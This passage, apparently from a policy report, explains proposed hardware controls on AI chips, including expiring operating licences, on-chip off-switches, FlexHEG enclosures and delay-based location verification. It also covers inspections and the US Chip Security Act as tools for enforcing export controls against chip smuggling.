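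The H100's existing counters would be the cheapest starting point. But Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they were made for debugging and software can access them through the firmware.

### Licences that expire

Metering only produces information, while a chip operating licence can slow or stop the chip. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed these licences mainly to enforce export controls. If BIS found that a company had obtained chips illegally, the manufacturer or regulator could refuse to renew the chips' licences.

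Kulp and colleagues designed a licensing method that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance. They were looking for technical features that would let BIS exempt some chips from the controls in entries 3A090 and 4A090, so the licence was meant to allow more sales. Intel On Demand already uses a similar method commercially, unlocking extra functions on a processor when the customer pays.

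At 1% of its normal speed, an H100 would perform about 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A small number of stolen chips would then be nearly useless for AI training, but 100,000 of them would, on paper, still have the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 licensed H100s, which is above the level at which BIS's remote access rule applies. A licence that stopped the chip completely would remove this remaining capacity.

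The licence is a small digital file. In Petrie's 2024 design, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, the regulator signs the file with a private key and the chip verifies the signature with a stored public key, so the owner can't forge one. The file identifies a particular chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Petrie called the method "offline licensing" because the chip can check the file without contacting the regulator.

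Regulators would have to decide how much computing each licence allows. If a licence covers a month of normal use, a smuggled chip could work for up to a month after its last renewal. Shorter licences would reduce that period but give legitimate owners more renewals to manage and more chances for something to go wrong.

Petrie estimated that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year with only a firmware update, provided they have features that the H100 seems to have. CNAS suggested using an early version as an extra precaution on planned exports to places with a high risk of diversion. It would help less with chips that smugglers already hold, because the smugglers have no reason to install the update. Petrie acknowledged that attackers could defeat a firmware licence, but thought this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

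### Limits on fast links

Another approach leaves each chip at full speed but limits how many can work together. Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data quickly within an approved group but only slowly with anything outside it. A customer could run ordinary AI services on one group but would struggle to combine many groups to train a leading model. BIS raised a similar idea in a request for public comment, with a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. By comparison, Nvidia rates the H100's fastest links at 900 gigabytes per second.

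O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which is more flexible. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and communicate only with other approved chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator could raise or lower. This would help when chips fail, as they often do in large clusters, because with a fixed set the operator would need a secure way to introduce every replacement.

The limit's effect depends largely on how often the groups need to exchange data. In ordinary training, chips share corrections to the model after each small step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a single link takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second and 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. If every step required that transfer, the limit would make training impractical.

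Newer methods exchange data much less often. The model INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers around the world that synchronised once every 38 minutes. If the model in the example could be trained this way, a 200-second transfer would add about 9% to each 38-minute interval. The limit would achieve little if this kind of training can keep up with the most advanced models, but Ansari cites researchers who think that is still unclear.

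The fixed set also has a security weakness that licences do not share. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips might be enough to carry data between groups. By contrast, a smuggler who wants to use 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the licence on each one.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to build part of this mechanism. The H100 can encrypt data travelling between the chip and the server's main processor. Encrypting the direct links between GPUs as well would help protect valuable models from theft. Whoever controlled the keys could also decide which chips may communicate.

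### Thousands of small off-switches

A firmware licence typically relies on a single security system, so an attacker who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. Without a valid licence, the block would stop performing that operation, and the chip's results would be wrong.

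When the chip powers on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. Once the block has verified the signature, it increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The block halts when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie made "off" the default because no one can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown building.

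Each block is mostly the circuit that verifies signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, with some room for the rest of the block, Petrie estimated 40,000 transistors per block. So 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block per day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches one from any earlier licence is about one in 10^25.

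The blocks store only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract from them. But a thief who obtained the authoriser's private key could license every chip that accepts that key, and if every copy of the key were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposed keeping backups, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key. Some blocks could also use different cryptographic methods, or none, so that a weakness in one method wouldn't unlock the whole chip.

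Petrie's main argument is that the blocks would be hard to disable on many chips, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each one without damaging the circuits beside them. The design aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from using more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a state with its own chip laboratories would be harder, and Petrie treats that as a more ambitious goal.

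Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that they need extra circuits to stop secrets leaking through power use and to detect deliberate electrical faults. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it probably doesn't rule out the design, since blocks ten times as large would still use only 5% of the H100's transistors. Petrie points out that the blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty one could disrupt legitimate use. Petrie adds that each renewal sends kilobytes of random numbers out of the data centre, and owners may worry that someone could hide confidential data in them.

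### FlexHEG: a separate processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would be able to enforce or verify many rules, whereas an off-switch enforces only the rule that a chip needs a licence. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that no one be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it in 2025.

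Petrie and colleagues describe a design in which the AI chip shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. Guarantee processors in different machines can combine their records to support a statement about a whole training run. For example, a developer could prove that training a model used less than an agreed number of FLOP without revealing the exact number or the model.

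If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the device's private keys, so the device can no longer sign valid statements. Owners or regulators could also choose a stronger response that destroys the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues mainly had agreements between rival states in mind. The United States and China might both be willing to limit a dangerous kind of training if each could confirm that the other was doing the same, but neither would want to show the other its models. A FlexHEG could report only the fact they had agreed to share. It could also enforce a rule, such as requiring safety tests during large training runs, and several governments could share the power to change that rule. The guarantee processor might need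 a firmware update every three months for the AI chip to keep running.

The guarantee processor can distinguish two uses of a chip only if their computations differ. A company looking for flaws in its own software may run the same computation as a hacker looking for flaws in someone else's. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit and suggest combining FlexHEGs with inspections and intelligence work.

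The enclosure is also hard to engineer because it has to resist intrusion while letting out the large amount of heat that an AI chip produces. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all traffic through one processor would reduce performance. That processor is a single point of failure, although designers can concentrate their defences around it.

Early versions could be simpler. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to existing AI chips and repurposing the network card, which already handles a server's traffic. Locks, seals and cameras could provide some physical security in the meantime.

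States would also need to trust the factories that make the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest publishing the designs, placing representatives of rival states in the factories and taking apart about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone slipped *n* altered devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 10% for 100 devices, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration.

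### How ready are these controls?

Ansari's taxonomy from April 2026 rates its 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or commercial systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are only concepts. Where published sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

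| Control | Who proposed it | Main purpose | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Already on commercial chips; CNAS proposed using it for governance | Prove a chip's identity and firmware | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D against states |
| Counting operations | Shavit; Kulp and colleagues | Check the size of training runs | Requires R&D |
| Chip operating licence | CNAS; Kulp and colleagues; Petrie | Make diverted chips less useful | Requires R&D |
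| Limits on fast links | Kulp and colleagues | Prevent unauthorised large clusters | Speculative |
| Distributed off-switches | Petrie | Keep licences effective under physical attack | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Petrie and colleagues | Verify or enforce rules between states | Requires R&D |

All the mechanisms that Ansari rates as fully deployable work outside the chip. They include cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. Petrie's estimate that firmware licences could be ready within a year is more optimistic than Ansari's rating, but the two partly measure different things. Engineers could probably make a licence work on an H100 fairly soon, but it would take longer to make one that a determined owner couldn't remove.

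### Who could defeat them?

Whether a chip is "tamper-proof" depends on the attacker, so Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. The first is companies that want to avoid the cost of licences or reporting. They would mostly look for software weaknesses, such as poorly protected firmware, and properly enforced secure boot could stop many of them.

The second tier is well-funded non-state groups. They could buy equipment for physical attacks and might succeed against selected chips, but would find it hard to carry out those attacks on an industrial scale. The third tier is states. Their specialist laboratories can examine a chip and alter its circuits, but even they could not economically do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A more serious danger is that a state could interfere with a chip's design or manufacture, because a single hidden flaw could then appear in an entire production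 run.

Aarne, Fist and Withers classify attackers by how willing they are to be caught and how much they will spend. A cloud company that needs future export licences has a lot to lose if it is caught, while a government that has openly abandoned an agreement has less to lose and may be willing to spend heavily to break the controls.

This difference affects what kind of physical protection is useful. A tamper-evident chip shows permanent signs of interference, a standard Ansari compares to the way international nuclear inspectors work. Tamper evidence can deter a company whose data centre is regularly inspected, but it doesn't help with a smuggled chip that no inspector sees. Protecting that chip requires a licence that expires or a device that erases its own keys.

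An attacker would have to defeat controls on thousands of chips to train a leading model, which favours the defence. But Aarne and Petrie note that compromising one device might be enough to steal a powerful model from a protected system.

### Heim's caution and the proponents' replies

Lennart Heim is one of the best-known advocates of governing AI through computing power, but he has been cautious about building controls into chips. According to Ansari, Sastry, Heim and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven" in 2024. Ansari also cites another work in which Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies could not yet verify the details of a customer's workload without seeing its code or data.

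Heim also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to compare six ways for states to check each other's AI development. According to the paper, on-chip features could provide the clearest view of what chips are doing but present "severe security challenges", partly because a state may not trust the other side's chip suppliers. Owners might also have to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.

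Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to get around technical checks, both on and off the chip, until research makes substantial progress. Meanwhile, states could use whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and their own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues are also wary of checks that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against a chip.

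This doesn't mean that the controls can't work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, and one of those colleagues, Kulp, led the RAND study that proposed expiring licences. They also set a very high standard, because they want methods that would work against a state determined to hide a violation.

Proponents reply that a control can be useful before it reaches that standard. Ansari argues that a control aimed at companies and non-state groups only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences, then adding tamper-evident hardware, and relying on stronger protection only after testing. Petrie and colleagues concede that early FlexHEGs may have weaker security, but argue that research has to start years before governments need the results.

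The case for gradual introduction seems strongest for controls on exports to companies that want to keep buying chips. These companies would have a reason to cooperate, and BIS could still use its existing powers if a control failed. The case is weaker for treaties, where one side might relax its own restrictions because it trusted the other side's chips. Existing treaty proposals reflect some of this caution. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed plans for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four on-chip verification and three firmware licences.

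### How long would it take?

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure controls. Aarne, Fist and Withers expected it to take another four years for enough chips to have them, according to Ansari. Together, these steps would take five and a half to eight years. If companies began at the start of 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

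Manufacturers will sell many more chips in the meantime. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued, the total computing power of chips without the new controls would be about 3.5 times today's after 18 months of development, and 28 times today's after four years. Once controlled chips went on sale, the same growth would shrink the older chips' share of the total. If every new chip had the controls, that share would be about 4% four years later, even if no older chips had worn out. The older chips would still be powerful enough for many uses, and a country that refused the new ones could keep running them.

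Ansari adds that chipmaking may not stay concentrated until the new designs are ready. If Chinese manufacturers catch up before then, the United States will have less power to decide what advanced chips contain.

Chip companies would have to do most of the development themselves. As an incentive, CNAS proposed giving them more access to foreign markets: the Commerce Department would promise looser export rules for chips with specified security features. In a later primer, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with those features from new export restrictions, so that a company could invest in them without fearing that the next rule would block its sales abroad anyway.

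## How can a chip's location be checked?

Checking where a chip is would take less new engineering than metering its work or making it depend on a licence, and Congress is closer to requiring it than to requiring any other chip-level control. GPS would be unreliable for this because satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. One research team faked them with about $200 of equipment. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

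Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe both cases in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They conclude that the most promising method for AI chips is delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must come from nearby.

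### From delay to distance

The method needs a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. A basic check has four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number, as it does in an attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

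The signature prevents a machine closer to the landmark from answering in the chip's place. If that machine forwards the challenge to the chip, the extra distance adds to the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

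A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds 100 km to this limit.

Brass and Aarne gave an example using measured signal times between real data centres. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between Tokyo and Osaka. If a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka at that speed, it must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. From Shanghai the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka, although Shanghai is about 1,400 km away.

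The slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Shanghai, because a chip in Tokyo could produce the same delay if its connection were congested or indirect, or if its owner deliberately held back the answer. Internet routes can be very indirect. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. The formula turns 356 milliseconds into a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow wouldn't rule out any location.

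A fast reply can show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one can't show that it is inside. Showing that a chip is outside may be enough for export enforcement, because BIS doesn't need a chip's exact position if its owner can show that it isn't in a forbidden country. If the owner repeatedly fails to show this, BIS has a reason to investigate.

The time limit for each landmark depends on how far it is from forbidden territory. Singapore is a little under 2,000 km from the island of Hainan, so a chip that replied to a Singapore landmark within 19 milliseconds could not be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A well-connected chip in Kuala Lumpur, only about 300 km from Singapore, should easily meet that limit. Brass and Aarne estimated that covering the world would take several dozen landmarks at most, with most of them in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted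 and forbidden countries are close together.

Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. A cautious verifier could therefore assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no link can exceed. But the circle for the Tokyo chip would then grow to about 1,400 km and reach the Chinese coast, so an honest owner would fail the check. Based on some trials with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought this could happen in more than half of cases.

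### Making it work on real networks

An unsigned memo with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics to describe how a full system might run. Landmarks at known positions would first measure the delays among themselves to establish how delay relates to distance on each region's networks. They would then estimate distances using a curve that holds for about 95% of those measurements. This gives much tighter estimates than the speed of light does, but the curve is a statistical rule that fails for the remaining 5%.

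Each landmark would time the chip's reply repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only make a reply slower. Combining the estimates from several landmarks would then give the region where the chip probably is. One study cited in the unsigned memo was accurate to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another had similar results in the United States with 450. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Gdansk, Poland, or Kaliningrad, Russia, which are about 100 km apart. The memo recommends using more landmarks or a secure form of satellite positioning near such borders.

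The owner has to cooperate, because data-centre firewalls normally block such messages. Most AI chips also can't run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor would handle the messages and pass the challenge to the AI chip. The designers would have to make sure this processor could not copy the AI chip's key.

False alarms are probably the main practical problem. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the method in a few exercises and found that false alarms might be frequent. The unsigned memo proposes comparing measurements taken over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

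#### Cost and readiness

Brass and Aarne judged that chipmakers could add the method to existing chips through software alone, and that setting it up and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. They estimated that each landmark would cost up to $6,500 a year to run, so 50 landmarks would cost at most $325,000 a year.

More recent figures are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites less than $1 million for developing the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. At $6,500 per server, even the lower annual figure would pay for about 385 landmarks, so it seems to allow for a much denser network. Either estimate is small compared with a large chipmaker's profits.

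Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It shows that a current chip can sign a challenge and answer in time. A prototype can't show how often the method would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips on poor networks, or how well it would work against owners trying to defeat it.

#### What the method misses

A chip can answer a landmark only when it is switched on and connected. The method therefore cannot locate chips in a ship's container, a warehouse or a data centre with no outside connection. A chip might never answer because it has been diverted, or because it is broken or unsold. BIS could tell these cases apart more easily if it kept a registry of who owned each chip and where it should be.

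Owners can also manipulate the delays. Slowing replies makes the location estimate less precise, but a strict time limit counters this because a chip that replies too late fails the check. Unusually fast private connections are a greater problem for estimates calibrated to ordinary internet speeds. They matter less if the verifier relies only on the physical limit on signal speed.

An attacker who took over some of the landmarks could falsify the times directly. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside an adversary's territory would be the most exposed.

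The location check also depends on the chip's private key, which someone with physical access might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

For these reasons Brass and Aarne don't expect the method to stop a government that doesn't mind being caught. They compare it to an email spam filter, which is useful because it stops most crude attempts. A company that wants to continue buying American chips would have to keep producing plausible replies from every diverted chip, and one mistake could expose it.

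### Documents, inspections and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based checks with several other methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could start using within about a year. They rate each method on how widely it is already used, how hard it is to evade and how much access it requires.

| Method | What the checker does | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
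| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and checks chips against records | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras in the data centre | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
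| Video walkthrough | Directs an employee who carries a camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Orders the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Times the chip's replies to landmarks | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not tests. A "high" rating means a method is hard to evade even for well-funded groups linked to a state. That rating seems generous for delay-based checks, given Brass and Aarne's doubts about hostile governments and the weaknesses listed in the same paper as the ratings. "Medium" might be fairer until someone tests the method against skilled attackers.

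#### Following the paper trail

Tracing documents is the cheapest way to start checking a chip's location, but it depends on records that the companies under suspicion may have written themselves. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Following every chip through that network would be impractical. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks mainly help confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

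#### Visiting the data centre

An inspector can compare serial numbers with BIS's records, but those records list what a company has received, not what it should have in stock today. BIS could require more companies to keep inventory logs, as it already does for certain approved data centres. Serial numbers alone aren't enough, because stickers are easy to move. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend testing whether the equipment works and, where possible, getting a signed attestation from a powered-on chip.

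Inspections are also expensive for an agency with limited staff, so the paper proposes them only for risky exports and cases where another check has raised suspicion.

Checking by video is cheaper. International nuclear inspectors already use tamper-resistant cameras, and a data centre could install similar ones that film each other as well as the chips. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an auditor could direct an employee around the building by video. The main danger is an AI-generated fake feed. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

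In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. An inspector who visits only the data centres on BIS's list could similarly miss chips kept elsewhere.

#### Asking for chips back

In a random return programme, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Officials would check each chip and return it. Inspectors wouldn't need to travel to the owner's site or get access to it.

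A small sample can expose large-scale diversion. If an operator has secretly moved 10% of its chips abroad, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.9^30). If it has moved 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95%.

The burden on data centres may be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year, so 30 requests would be noticeable but manageable. BIS could also lend replacements.

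The deadline has to be short, or an owner could fetch the chip from wherever it had gone. Even 24 hours might be enough to fly a single chip from southern China to Singapore, though repeating this for many chips would be expensive and risky. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Delay-based checks could run continuously, and a suspicious result could lead to a video inspection and then a visit. This makes sense because delay-based checks can test thousands of chips every day, but not ones that are switched off. Inspectors can count those, though they can visit only a few sites.

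### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has built the delay-based method into a commercial product, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. Data-centre operators can install the software to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their GPUs. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it also estimates where the chips are from the delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers. The software relies on Nvidia's confidential-computing features and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, while the company looked for ways to support older models.

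Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The software was optional, so it could be useful to customers who want to track their own equipment without helping to catch smugglers, who have no reason to install it.

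On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for use in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customer sites after delivery. The company now describes the measures as a way to "combat smuggling and diversion".

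Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That would be a substantial trial, but some AI developers have more chips than that in a single cluster. Nvidia also imposes the new requirement itself, on certain customers, so it can decide whom to cover and could later relax the requirement. A federal rule would apply to its competitors too.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

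Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The original Senate text, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The bill covered chips in entry 3A090, computers in entry 4A090 and products in closely related entries, and it also applied to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

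Anyone with an export licence would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. BIS could check the chips' locations itself and keep a record of where each one was and who was using it. This would provide much of the information missing from today's export reports.

The original bill would also have required Commerce and the Defense Department to study controls other than location checks within a year, including ways to check what chips were computing and ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of completing the study.

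Congress later softened the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, extended the deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which fits a method that isn't part of the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Huizenga then offered a much longer version, with several changes, as an amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

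| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Products | Entries 3A090 and 4A090, and related entries | Similar entries, but only data-centre products; no ordinary processors or network switches |
| Accepted methods | Location verification by any feasible technique | Audits, company declarations, delay-based checks or other reliable methods |
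| Reporting | Licence holders must report diversion or tampering | The final rule may require reports when a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be |
| Further studies | Include checking workloads and changing how smuggled chips work | Focus on tampering and better detection; neither of those two methods is listed |
| Later requirements | Commerce must impose controls it finds appropriate | Commerce may impose them |

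The accepted methods are the most important change. A company could satisfy the 2026 version through regular on-site audits, which require no new function in the chip. It could also use periodic declarations from a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if that company controls their operation, repair and disposal. Delay-based verification is a third option. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might demand delay-based checks in Malaysia but accept declarations from an American cloud company in Germany.

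Under the amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a geofence that stops a chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, because the June 2026 wording leaves BIS's other legal powers untouched and would not stop BIS from using one of them to impose such a feature. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process.

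Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. It would have to send Congress a detailed justification at least 30 days in advance.

If the president signed this version on 20 December 2026, the report to Congress would be due in mid-July 2027, the draft rules in mid-September and the final rule by 20 December. That would leave only about three months to consider public comments on the draft.

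The Senate's version of the defence bill already included the Act in November, according to The Korea Times. People familiar with the final negotiations told Eastland that there had been "minimal changes" to the three chip bills, but negotiators had not released the joint text by 4 December, so some of these details may still differ.

### Is the requirement feasible?

The chip industry mainly objects that nobody has shown the requirement would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, Infobae reports. In an earlier letter, trade associations argued that the technology needed years of further review.

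Supporters reply that the technology is already available. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, said in 2025 that much of it was built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The group regards calls for more study as a delaying tactic.

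Nvidia's statements to Congress seem to have varied. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), former congressional staffers told the news outlet Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that its chips couldn't be located, that doing so would need entirely new technology, and that any such system would be easy to fool. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not confirm this.

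The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that Nvidia can't estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. The industry has a stronger case when it says the method is untested as a way to enforce the law. Nobody has published results from a large trial in which some owners tried to fake their chips' locations. The unsigned memo favours the method but says its accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

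But the objection is weaker against the June 2026 text than against the original bill. The newer text requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and it allows audits, which inspectors already carry out. It also gives Commerce 210 days to study the options. Because of this flexibility, the Act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. If Commerce accepted an annual audit for most exports, a chip could be missing for months before anyone noticed. The CAIS Action Fund defends audits as an option for sites that have to stay offline, but the text allows them more broadly.

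Companies might choose delay-based checks anyway because of cost. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest of the accepted options. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track sensitive shipments endorsed the bill in June. These companies have relevant technical experience, but they could also gain business from a tracking requirement.

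Supporters also argue that an imperfect check is worth having. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early sign of suspicious activity would help BIS decide where to investigate and raise smugglers' risk of being caught. Critics can fairly answer that many false alarms would instead take up the time of an agency that is already short of staff. Whether the check helped BIS would depend on the false-alarm rate. If 1% of 500,000 chips that had not been smuggled failed the check each month, BIS would have 5,000 failures to explain, although chips in the same building would often fail together for the same reason.

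Some technology policy experts worry that tracking would trouble customers who value their privacy and could lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A delay measurement reveals only a rough location and nothing about a customer's data. The concern about later controls is harder to dismiss, because Foster's original plan in 2025 would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify an operating licence before it connects.

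## Which failures of export control would chip-level controls fix?

The effect that a location check or an operating licence could have depends on how China gets access to advanced chips. Smugglers have shipped chips there under false labels, and the US government has allowed some sales. Chinese companies also use many other chips over a network, while the chips stay outside China.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

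CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so CNAS built a statistical model from known cases, multiplying the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle in a year. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a possible range from 1% to 40%.

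A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

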